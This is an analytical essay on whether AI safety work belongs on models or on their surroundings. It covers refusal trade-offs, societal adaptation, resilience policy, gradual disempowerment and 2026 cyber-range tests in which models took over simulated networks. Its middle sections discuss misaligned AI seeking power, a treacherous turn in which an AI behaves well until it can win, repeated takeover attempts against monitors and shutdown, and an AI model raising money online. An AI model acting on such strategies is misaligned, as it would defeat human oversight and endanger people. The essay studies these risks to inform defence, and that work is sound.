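Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 10,000 requests for a business email is for phishing, that each phishing email does $1,000 of damage, that refusing would prevent half of that damage, and that an honest email is worth $1 to its sender. Refusing these requests then saves 5 cents per request and costs about $1, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument clearly holds in this case.

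Suppose that one in a million requests for help with a dangerous virus comes from a would-be terrorist, who has a 1% chance of causing an attack that does $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is then $1,000 per request. If answering an honest user is worth $20, the case for refusing depends on how much of that harm refusal prevents. Preventing a tenth saves $100 per request, which supports O'Keefe's position, while preventing a hundredth saves only $10, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's.

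Much of the argument about biological weapons is therefore about s. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is small because the information is already on the internet. The hard parts are getting materials, growing the organism without killing it or infecting oneself, and spreading it, and most questions about those steps are ordinary biology questions. They were writing about the models of early 2024. A model that can explain from a photograph why a culture failed helps a terrorist more than a search engine does, so s has probably risen since.

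Sexual images of children are harmful whoever asks for them, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a model should refuse to produce them. Restricting the model is less effective against disinformation. They cite research which found that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones did, so even a model that never produced a falsehood could help a propagandist, who would add the misleading context himself.

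Fake nude images of real people are the most revealing case. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed these as an exception, until a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented, which is the same kind of problem as with the phishing email. But refusing to make any nude images takes fairly little away from users, and many developers do refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the model lacks the context, but it was still a sensible place for the fix, which is more or less O'Keefe's point.

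Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest when nobody is misusing the model. They say themselves that if a model gives voters wrong information about an election, researchers learn something by studying the model. If a model pursues a goal that its developer never intended, a lack of information about the user isn't the cause.

Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that defences outside the model have a large cost, which falls mostly on people other than AI developers. A bank that has to retrain its staff because any voice on the phone might be fake pays for the retraining itself. They think developers have a moral duty to bear some of this cost, but they see no legal tool to make them. Until there is one, a filter at one AI company may be preferable to staff training at a thousand banks, even when the training works slightly better.

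### Adapting to capabilities that spread

The missing-context argument would hold even if only one company in the world had AI. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, instead started from a world in which more and more people can build it. They distinguish *adaptation* from measures that change which AI capabilities exist and who gets them. Adaptation takes those capabilities and their spread as given and changes the rest of society to reduce the harm they do.

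Their argument depends on falling costs. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. If the price had kept falling at that rate, it would have been $46,000 by 2024 and $4,600 by 2026. A rule covering every model as capable as GPT-3 would at first have applied to a few companies, but enforcing it would eventually have required inspecting hobbyists' homes.

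A government could instead regulate only the most capable models at any given time, and Bernardi and colleagues think this may remain feasible for longer. But the release of a better model does not make an older one less dangerous, and the older one keeps getting cheaper. Restrictions on a capability therefore mostly delay its spread. Even the delay is uncertain, because some developers release models without safeguards, users remove them, and models leak. Meta's Llama leaked online a week after the company began sharing it with researchers on request.

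Bernardi and colleagues describe a chain of five stages: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it in a way that could do harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to wider damage. Adaptation applies to the last three stages. *Avoidance* makes the harmful use harder or less attractive, *defence* makes it less likely to succeed, and *remedy* limits the damage afterwards. Against phishing, a company could keep staff contact details private, let few employees open its most sensitive files, and plant false documents among the real ones so that a thief can't trust what he has stolen.

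One of their three worked examples is a manipulated election. In it, a group that wants to keep a candidate's supporters at home uses AI to copy her voice and spreads a fake recording of her telling them the vote has moved to Thursday.

Avoidance would try to stop the group from doing this. A law can make election interference a crime, and social media companies can require proof that each new account belongs to a human, so that the group can't use thousands of fake ones. If the recording gets out anyway, defence would try to prevent the initial harm, which is that some voters believe it. This could include campaigns that teach people to check such claims, software that helps companies spot and label faked audio, and a digital record attached to the candidate's genuine recordings to show where they came from.

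If many supporters stay at home regardless, the wrong candidate may win, and the public may lose trust in elections. The remedy is an impartial, public investigation and, in extreme cases, another vote. Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have rerun votes for reasons other than AI, so at least some countries know how to do it.

These measures can interfere with each other. Bernardi and colleagues mention that politicians may dismiss genuine recordings as fakes, and a campaign that makes voters more suspicious could help them do it. They offer the example only as an aid to brainstorming and make no claim about how likely the threat is or how well the measures would work. Narayanan and Kapoor observed in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the AI election manipulation many people had expected had not happened, whereas the harm that flattering chatbots did to some users'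 mental health surprised most observers. A government that had prepared only for the threats it expected would not have been ready for this harm. This is a reason to build what Bernardi and colleagues call *resilience*, the general capacity to keep spotting risks, choosing responses and checking whether they work.

It's doubtful whether society can adapt fast enough. Bernardi and colleagues give road safety and smoking as examples of successful adaptation, but measures against smoking took decades after people widely understood the danger. The falling costs that make restrictions temporary also leave less time to adapt. The two approaches therefore depend on each other, since a delay is only useful if somebody uses it to build defences. Bernardi and colleagues worried that readers would take their paper as a call to do less work on models, which they still considered crucial. They compared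 adaptation to AI with climate adaptation, which gets 27% of climate finance by one OECD estimate, but they didn't propose a share for AI.

### One robot in two buildings

Safety engineers had a different reason to look beyond the model. They had always assessed machines where people use them. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this *downstream* safety. They call most work on general-purpose models, in which developers test what a model can do before anyone knows what it will be used for, *upstream* safety.

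Their example is a humanoid robot. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can use and take particular care over its control software. In a factory the people at risk are probably the maintenance staff, and the most important precaution may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work and switch it back on from a safe distance. Testing the robot in a laboratory wouldn't show which precaution it needed.

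Even a simple part is hard to assess when its use is unknown. One of the three researchers had advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A carmaker might fit one to each wheel, or one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or use them only at the back. Analysing all these arrangements was more complicated than analysing one actual car. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor.

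McDermid and colleagues point out that how reliable a model has to be also depends on its use. They note that safety engineers may aim for at most one dangerous failure in a million hours, while attempts to jailbreak AI models had success rates in the tens of percent. Suppose a model that helps to control a drug pump makes one dangerous error every ten hours. The pump can still meet the target if the checks around the model catch all but one error in 100,000. Those checks must not share the model's weaknesses. McDermid and colleagues are sceptical of using one AI to check another, because two models trained on the same data are likely to make similar mistakes.

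They would still test the models and pass the results on to the engineers downstream. If the tests showed that models do worse on unfamiliar data, engineers working on a self-driving car trained in France would check how it handles German road signs and, with more concern, British roads. They would combine the general test results with evidence about the particular use in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for that use. A shipping regulator could then judge an AI that plans voyages, while a national AI regulator looked for dangers that cross sectors, such as the booking systems for every form of transport failing at once.

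This answer is better than either slogan. A model has weaknesses and error rates that engineers need to know, but its safety depends on how they use it. This answer works less well for misuse, because criminals won't write a safety case for what they plan to do with a model.

### Resilience as policy

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor turned their view of misuse into a general policy. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, expect its effects to take decades, and think people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning the true risk may be zero and research could help determine whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that seemed to have a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until astronomers took more measurements.

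They therefore reject *nonproliferation*, which tries to limit who can get powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The methods for building such models are widely known and the cost keeps falling. They add that if everybody depends on a few approved models, one flaw can affect everybody, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

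Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, by which they mean acting in advance to make harm from shocks less frequent and less severe. They expect many of the measures to help whatever AI turns out to be. These include protecting the free press and whistleblowers, hiring technical experts into government, and setting up early warning systems. Other measures, such as encouraging open-weight models and dividing oversight among several regulators, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these too, but cautiously and while staying ready to change course.

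That is hard to reconcile with the same essay's principle that policies should help, or at least do no harm, even if their assumptions prove wrong. It is also harder to change course on open weights than to merge two regulators, because a government can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, in which they asked why governments had done so little about resilience. They explained that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies more or less alone. This is plausible but awkward for their proposal, because the policy they recommend requires competent government and they describe the government as sclerotic.

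### Agreement from opposite premises

These authors all ended up near the conclusion of the 2021 agenda, but they did not get there by the same route:

| Authors | Main reason to look beyond the model | Role of work on models |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Bad surroundings can make even a reliable model dangerous | Three of the four problems |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | A model can't see what makes a request harmful | Useful, but secondary against misuse |
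| Bernardi and colleagues | Dangerous capabilities get cheaper and spread | Crucial, but less effective over time |
| McDermid and colleagues | The same machine poses different risks in different places | Evidence for assessing each use |

The papers weren't completely independent. Bernardi et al. and McDermid et al. both cite a 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks that Hendrycks co-wrote, though neither cites the 2021 agenda.

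In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for the magazine *Asterisk* with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon becomes superhuman. Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the 2021 agenda, brought the group together and wrote the first draft. Both sides agreed that nobody should rely on alignment as the last line of defence, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments need more technical expertise. They thought these policies would make sense in any future.

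Narayanan and Kapoor disagreed about alignment with the *AI 2027* authors, who think it is extremely important for AI that matches or exceeds the best humans because they expect other controls to fail against such AI. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they predict that self-improving AI will make Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about what AI can't do "moot". *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by another critic, accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, but because AI is abnormal and will give attackers such powerful tools that defenders will need them too.

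This agreement is useful to a government that can't wait for the experts to settle their differences. If better hospital security is worth its price whether AI resembles electricity or becomes superhuman, the government can pay for it now. The agreement is much weaker evidence that the conclusion is true, because the experts start from contradictory premises, and some of those premises must be false. Narayanan and Kapoor expect defences against criminals to protect people from misaligned AI as well. If they are wrong about how capable AI will become, those defences may fail in the cases where misaligned AI would do the most harm.

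The authors agree on a modest claim, that a model's surroundings affect the harm it causes and deserve some effort. Only Narayanan and Kapoor say that the main defences belong there, and none of them compares what a year of a safety researcher's time would achieve in a hospital with what it would achieve on a model.

The two pairs agree even less on particular projects. The 2021 agenda proposed AI forecasting tools for political leaders, but Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Narayanan and Kapoor would also encourage open-weight models to improve resilience, whereas Hendrycks and Mazeika worried about how easily people can copy a model's weights.

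## 2025 and 2026: whether a stronger society helps against misaligned or dominant AI

Most attackers so far have been human criminals, who have limited skill and give up when an attack stops being profitable. Two dangers from AI don't involve such attackers. In the first, an AI much more capable than people pursues a goal nobody intended and looks for whatever weakness remains. Better defences help against misaligned AI up to some unknown level of capability, but they might only delay one this capable. In the second, every AI does what its user asks, yet people lose their influence because companies, governments and cultures stop needing them. Most of the useful work against this loss of influence is on the systems around models, but it has little to do with software patches and backups.

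### An AI that keeps looking for weaknesses

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that developers using current methods will almost certainly fail to give a superhuman AI the goals they intend, and that humanity would lose the conflict that followed. They don't claim to know how it would lose. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they compare the AI to the chess program Stockfish, which will predictably beat a human even though nobody can predict its moves. On this view, a government that closes the ten most likely routes to a takeover could still lose to an AI that uses another one.

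MIRI's *The Problem* gives the reasoning behind this. A system that can finish long projects has to be good at getting round obstacles, because something always goes wrong. If its goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall is. Any attempt to switch the system off or change its goal is also an obstacle, and presumably a firewall is too. MIRI adds that developers normally get AI to work by trial and error, which they can't do if the first serious error kills everybody.

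The chapter *Single-Agent Safety* in Hendrycks's textbook supports part of this. It describes misaligned systems that seek power as "adversarial in a way that most hazards are not". The more capable such an AI was, the better it could anticipate efforts to stop it. It would be harder to defend against than the criminals who chose among badly protected utilities, because it could find new weaknesses instead of picking from a fixed list. The chapter treats power-seeking by misaligned AI as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but extremely bad outcome, and suggests that AI may seek power in fewer circumstances than people used to assume.

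The chess comparison leaves out the starting position. Stockfish and its opponent begin with equal pieces, but a grandmaster can beat it if it starts without its queen. An AI would start with whatever access people had given it, perhaps to a company's servers and a bank account, and it could try to get more. One language model with an account on X asked its audience for money to hire a server, and by September 2025 it held more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. Work on the systems around a model can take away some of this access and money, but it can't make the model less capable, and a capable enough AI might win with very little.

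Yudkowsky and Soares go further. They think that even an AI about as clever as a "moderately genius human" would win, because it could copy itself almost instantly, think much faster than people and work without breaks. If so, there is hardly any range of ability in which an AI is dangerous but society can still stop it. Lawfare's response to the book lists three questions that the book leaves open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves use milder language in *Resources for Chapter 6*, the book's online supplement, where they call trying to counter or contain a superintelligence "a dicey affair".

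### Failed attempts and the value of delay

How much better defences help depends on how often an AI's attempts succeed and how many attempts it gets before people stop it. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds and k the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
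|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 10% | 33% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 99% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.999% | nearly 100% |

Society has a good chance against the AI in the top row if somebody notices the first failure and acts on it. The AI in the bottom row would still have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, even if defences halved its chance of success per attempt to 45%. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect place superhuman AI in the bottom row. Systems in use in mid-2026 were probably nearer the top, since the evaluation group METR attributed the low risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's models mainly to their limited capabilities.

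An AI that recognised its chances were poor might not make the early, clumsy attempts that would expose it. It could behave well until it was strong enough to win, which the textbook calls a treacherous turn. But waiting is also risky for the AI, because developers keep replacing their models. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, suggests that if society removes the easiest routes to a takeover, a system that expects its developer to replace it soon may take big risks. Defences could then push an AI that would otherwise have waited into reckless attempts that people can catch. This would not work if the AI could count on its successor sharing its goals.

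The value of delay depends on what people can find out in the meantime. Suppose better defences lengthen a takeover from one year to three, and each year people have a 30% chance of discovering the plan and shutting the AI down. Their overall chance rises from 30% to 66%. If the AI hides so well that they have only a 2% chance each year, their overall chance rises only from 2% to 6%. The same defences would help much more alongside monitoring that finds misbehaving models, which is one reason to pursue both kinds of work together.

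Yudkowsky doubts that people would use the time well. In a 2025 comment on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, he addressed people who hope that gradual progress will keep defensive AI ahead of destructive AI. He asked where he could find the AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built it beforehand. It's a fair question, but a society that neglects one harm may still prepare for another, particularly one that frightens governments. He and Soares cite ozone depletion as a crisis that humanity dealt with effectively.

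*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a 2025 forum post, distinguishes a sudden attack, in which an AI exploits existing weaknesses before its developer has released it, from a slow takeover, in which the AI works its way into many systems and then strikes. Fixing software in advance helps against the sudden attack but helps less against the slow takeover, because by the time the AI strikes, operators may have given it passwords or put it in charge of repairs. The post also points out that defensive AI has to obey the law, which an attacking AI can ignore.

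Stronger defences might also discourage an AI from seeking power in the first place. *Single-Agent Safety* gives the example of a household robot sent to fetch milk. More money or political power would be useful to it, but it could get the milk long before it got either. Seeking power can also provoke retaliation, including from other AI systems, which will be getting more capable at the same time. The chapter therefore recommends better shared defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons, so that an AI has less to gain by attacking others. This is a decent argument about AI systems with modest goals and many rivals, but it gives little reassurance about one with an open-ended goal and good reason to expect to win.

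### Living without the machines for a while

If an AI runs on ordinary computers and electricity, people could in principle stop it by switching those off, but society depends on them too. Gruetzemacher argues that preparing society to live without some of its infrastructure would therefore reduce the risk from AI, even though none of the preparations changes a model.

He starts from the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. One kind of resilience tries to turn impossible cases into extremely costly ones. Engineers wouldn't have to outsmart the AI if they could rely on physical and mathematical limits that apply however clever it is. For example, a power station could keep a manual shutdown that no software can bypass. An AI would then have to rely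 on less certain methods, such as persuading the staff.

The other kind makes a shutdown survivable, mainly by securing supplies of food, medicine and power. Its value comes through the people who have to decide. Let

- P be the chance that the danger is real,
- L be the number of people it would kill,
- s be the share of those deaths that a shutdown would prevent, and
- C be the number of people the shutdown itself would kill.

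By this count, a shutdown saves lives on average if P × s × L > C.

Suppose, hypothetically, that an uncontrolled AI would kill a million people and a shutdown would prevent all those deaths, but the shutdown would itself kill 100,000 people by stopping deliveries of food and medicine. The government should wait until it thinks the danger is at least 10% likely to be real. If stockpiles and local generators cut the deaths from a shutdown to 10,000, it can act at 1%. Evidence of a hidden AI would probably arrive gradually, so the lower threshold could let the government act days or weeks earlier, when a shutdown is more likely to work.

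Gruetzemacher thinks this preparation could also deter an AI that is considering a takeover. A threat to shut down the power grid isn't very believable if carrying it out would starve the country. Deterrence only works on a system that compares its options and might lose.

The drawback of the same preparation is that, at a threshold of 1%, a government would expect most of its shutdowns to be false alarms, and each would still kill 10,000 people. The government also needs a way to estimate P, but Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework. If the AI has spread to other countries, one country's shutdown may prevent only a small share of the deaths, making s low. If the AI no longer depends on anything people control, s is zero and no amount of stored food makes a shutdown worthwhile.

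Even so, this seems to be the best reply to the claim that a stronger society only gains time, because such a society could take a measure that would otherwise do too much damage. Gruetzemacher calls strengthening society politically tractable because it doesn't require anyone to slow down AI development. That may be optimistic, since by his own account no state has acted on research into how to feed people after a global catastrophe.

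### When people stop being needed

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that could happen without AI rebelling or suddenly becoming more capable. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well largely because these systems need people to run. They think being needed may matter more than the influence people exert deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and that its effect is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society that didn't need its people.

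Farmers, drivers and baristas supply coffee to people who can pay for it, and most people can pay because somebody wants their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to paying for labour. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to more complicated work. If AI can do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply, there may be no more complicated work for people to move to. A company that keeps people in charge would then lose business to one that doesn't, even if its managers would rather keep them. The change can start before AI can do the work, because people have less reason to spend years training for a job they expect to disappear.

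Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI replaces them, citizens can lose this power even as they become richer. Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $70 billion of it from wages. AI then takes over most jobs, and the government raises $300 billion from AI companies and $10 billion from wages. It could easily pay everybody more than they used to earn. But a general strike that once threatened 70% of its revenue would now threaten about 3%, and the government may have automated the police as well.

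Kulveit and colleagues cite states that depend on oil revenue, which tend to be less accountable to their citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so government income that doesn't come from citizens needn't destroy institutions that already work. Norway isn't a full test of the theory, though, because it still needs its workers and taxes them heavily.

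An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which limits how harmful culture can become. If AI systems can write, spread and respond to ideas without human followers, a harmful ideology could last much longer. Human culture might also flourish while losing its influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal in the states where they live.

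These systems could correct one another, for example if a government taxed AI companies and shared out the money, but people would then depend on the government for their income just as the government stopped depending on them for its own. Companies could also use their growing profits to lobby against the tax. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but no longer decide much. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid them for land and energy, and they can't afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

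Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many important decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight, taxing AI revenue and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, since a country that gives up the economic benefits may fall behind one that doesn't. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

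### Would everybody lose power, or only most people?

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critic's rough notes, accepts that most people could lose influence but questions why everybody would. If AI earns no wages, the income from its work goes to the humans who own the machines. If it did earn wages, governments could tax them. So unless the AI is misaligned, a small group of owners and officials would probably end up with nearly all the power. The critic finds it hard to see how the presidents and chief executives in this group would lose that power, since they could ask an honest AI what was about to happen and there are few enough of them to reach a deal. The critic guesses that aligned AI leaving everybody powerless is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

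The paper already gives part of an answer by citing the English landed aristocracy, who owned a great deal at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. In a later online discussion, a co-author added that loyal AI representatives might be unable to solve problems that require everybody to cooperate. For example, if several small states in an arms race each had an AI diplomat that served it faithfully, the diplomats might negotiate peace, or they might compete to make threats that nobody can take back. The co-author was unsure which would happen, and thought the dispute depended on whether cooperation gets easier or harder when everybody gets smarter together.

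That answer is candid, but it does not refute the critic's main point. The aristocrats lost power to other people, so their case fits a concentration of power just as well as it fits everyone losing control. The claim that everyone would lose control needs much more support than the claim that most people would, though the difference may not be very comforting to most people.

The critic also objects that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, with better AI to help, so most of the work can wait. This is true of research, which gets easier once there is something to observe, but less true of political reform. In the tax example, workers could demand a guaranteed share of AI profits while a strike still threatened 70% of revenue, but they would have little to bargain with once it threatened only 3%. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the assumption, shared by gradual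 scenarios, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. A deep recession or a revolt might well interrupt it.

Whichever side is right, training models to obey their users more reliably won't solve the problem, because the models in this case already obey. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly concludes that much of the work would have to be done downstream, on how society adopts AI and whether people can meet their needs. Developers could still help by making models that tell users unwelcome truths, though the critic thinks competition might discourage them from doing so.

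Some work on the systems around models could even make things worse. The 2021 agenda proposed AI that advises leaders and defends networks. Both might prevent disasters, but they also reduce governments' need for human advisers and technicians. Gruetzemacher's preparations have the opposite effect. A country that can manage for a month without AI has to keep some people who know how to run its farms, hospitals and power stations, and those people keep some bargaining power. But the country also has to pay for skills it rarely uses, and competition tends to eliminate that kind of expense.

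### Capability, speed and number

Fast AI progress can undo defences that would otherwise be good enough. Suppose hospitals take six months to protect themselves against a new kind of attack. If better models bring one such attack a year, the hospitals are exposed half the time. If they bring one every three months, the hospitals are always exposed, even though they work just as hard. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the same concern about laws and institutions, which would have to handle big changes with little time for deliberation or trial and error. Fast progress therefore favours measures that people can finish in advance, such as food stores and manual switches, over those that need constant updating.

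The number of AI systems matters less than whether they act together. Ten AI monitors that are copies of one model may be no more likely to report a plot than a single monitor, much as layers of defence that share a weakness tend to fail together. Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI could defeat all of us combined*, from his blog Cold Takes, argues that AI systems no smarter than people could defeat humanity by sheer numbers, but it explicitly assumes that they coordinate. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require coordination, because ordinary competition between many obedient systems and their owners is enough to cause it.

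| Assumption | Value of work on the surroundings |
|---|---|
| Misaligned AI usually fails, and people have months to respond | Possibly decisive |
| Misaligned AI matches human experts, runs in many copies and improves quickly | Useful if the defences are ready beforehand |
| Misaligned AI can defeat any defence people could build | Futile once the AI exists |
| Obedient AI replaces people over many years | Decisive, mainly through laws, taxes and ownership |
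| Obedient AI replaces people within a few years | Decisive only if the main rules already exist |

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the third row likely, and it is the only row in which no work on the surroundings helps once the AI exists. But they also think alignment is far from solved, so instead of relying on work on models alone, they call for unprecedented cooperation to stop anyone from building superhuman AI. This is work on the surroundings too, because it means changing how rival companies and governments behave, and their behavior is as much a part of the surroundings as a hospital's backups are.

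## 2026: what incidents and tests show about models, infrastructure and institutions

Until 2026, much of the argument about AI and its surroundings relied on examples involving earthquakes, ferries and hypothetical utilities. By the end of that year, there were tests and incidents involving real AI systems, some of which could break into company networks without help. Of the concerns in the 2021 agenda, the 2026 evidence is fairly good on insecure software, patchy on poor institutional decisions and thin on conflict. Not all of it supports working on the systems around models. In the most demanding test, good defences seem to have stopped one generation of models and then failed against the next.

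### A hardened network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests whether models can take over simulated computer networks called *cyber ranges*. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Security professionals typically need about 20 hours to complete the range, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

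A much harder range, Zero Energy, followed in December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that it had stronger security and no deliberately planted weaknesses. The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. A security firm helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI gave three OpenAI models the goal of taking control of the research computers and let them decide how to do it.

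| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

One GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive had expected it to last much longer. The model succeeded twelve times in a row, so its true success rate on this network is unlikely to be below about 78%.

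The models changed while the network stayed the same, and success went from never to every time, which is evidence that the model matters. AISI's results offer only a rough test of how much the surroundings matter, by comparing similar models on differently defended networks. GPT-5.5 took over the weakly defended network in three of ten attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a later and presumably more capable model, never took over the hardened one. The two networks also differ in layout and in what the model has to achieve, so better defences may not explain the whole gap. If they explain much of it, they helped considerably against GPT-5.6 Sol but were not enough on their own to stop its successors.

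Several conditions made the models' task easier. AISI had switched off OpenAI's safeguards, so the hazard was greater than it would be with the public version. A setup error increased exposure by giving the models more initial access than AISI intended. The computers lacked recent security fixes, and AISI had turned off a built-in Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation, so vulnerability was higher than it had to be. The computers had automatic protection, but no security team, human or AI, responded to alarms, so the network had very little ability to cope.

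Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists these limits along with others that may instead have led the test to understate the models' abilities. The range had no real users and none of the forgotten old machines found on most company networks. AISI also thought that better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results. The setup error is the hardest limit to assess because nobody can say how the models would have done without it, though real networks have setup errors too.

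A security team is probably the change that would have mattered most, though Zero Energy can't show by how much. Suppose a team has a 10% chance in each hour of noticing the attack and stopping it. The chance that the attack finishes first depends on how long it takes:

| Run | Hours | Chance of finishing first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, median | 42.6 | 1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, median | 15.4 | 20% |
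| GPT-6.2 Astra, the run above | 5.3 | 57% |

The 10% figure is hypothetical, and a model might work more slowly to avoid defenders if it expected them. But the pattern should hold for any team that works at a constant pace. Such a team would have been nearly enough against GPT-6 Astra but much less useful against a model released soon afterwards.

### Power and water

For companies that run city power and water systems, the best 2026 evidence comes from Frenos, a security company that tested ten models on planning attacks against industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three of the models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in only 18% to 32%. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36% of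 attempts, and the best American open-weight model in 5%.

The test doesn't show that the models could cause a power cut, because nobody carried out their plans and Frenos gave the models information about their targets that a real attacker might have to collect. The figures therefore cover part of the hazard and don't measure exposure or vulnerability. Frenos also didn't name the models and, as a security company, it has some interest in alarming results.

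The frontier models may have scored low because they were worse at the task or because they refused to do it. If they refused, the results would support the case for work on models, since training would account for much of the difference between about 25% and 90%. Outsiders can't check which explanation is right because the models aren't named.

AISI has a little evidence, only from simulation, about whether models can carry out such an attack. The newer version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over Cooling Tower, a range that imitates an industrial control system, and it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

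Real industrial systems also differ from the invented utilities in two ways. First, a failed attack can still do harm. Industrial equipment can be sensitive to unexpected commands, so an attacker who fails to take control may still interrupt the water supply. Second, a utility may delay a security fix even when it has the money. Many operators are short of staff as well as money, and testing or upgrading their systems can interrupt service. If a water company thinks it has a 1% chance of an attack this year and a 5% chance that the upgrade will cut off a town for a day, waiting may look reasonable, though less so as the chance of an attack rises.

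NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames some of this on past underspending, saying that "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations exposed. It also warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The complaint about old equipment would be fair even if that forecast turned out wrong.

*SoK*, a review by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, covers both AI used inside infrastructure and AI used by attackers. It describes a hypothetical electricity company whose AI assistant relies on manuals and incident records. Somebody tampers with one of those sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe change to the grid. A tired operator who is short of time accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. Neighbouring systems come under strain, and other automated tools then reuse the same wrong information.

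A better model might spot the bad advice. The company could also limit what the assistant can do, require approval from someone who isn't under time pressure, and keep a way to undo the change. Thapa and colleagues conclude that the most effective defences are rarely changes to the model alone. They treat an organisation's capacity to respond as a separate dimension of risk, because a slow response makes every other problem worse. They base their conclusion on a qualitative reading of the literature, without measured comparisons between defences, so it deserves less weight than a test result would.

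Still, ability to cope looks like the best place to start for power and water, partly because operators have few alternatives. They can't control which models attackers use, and they can't patch quickly without endangering the service, but they can usually arrange to run a pump by hand.

### The theft from Binance

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) summarises the company's account of a campaign that began in June. In September, people posing as recruiters compromised an engineer's computer, and over the following weeks the thieves worked their way towards the systems that move customers' money. The FBI blamed a North Korean state group, and North Korea denied it.

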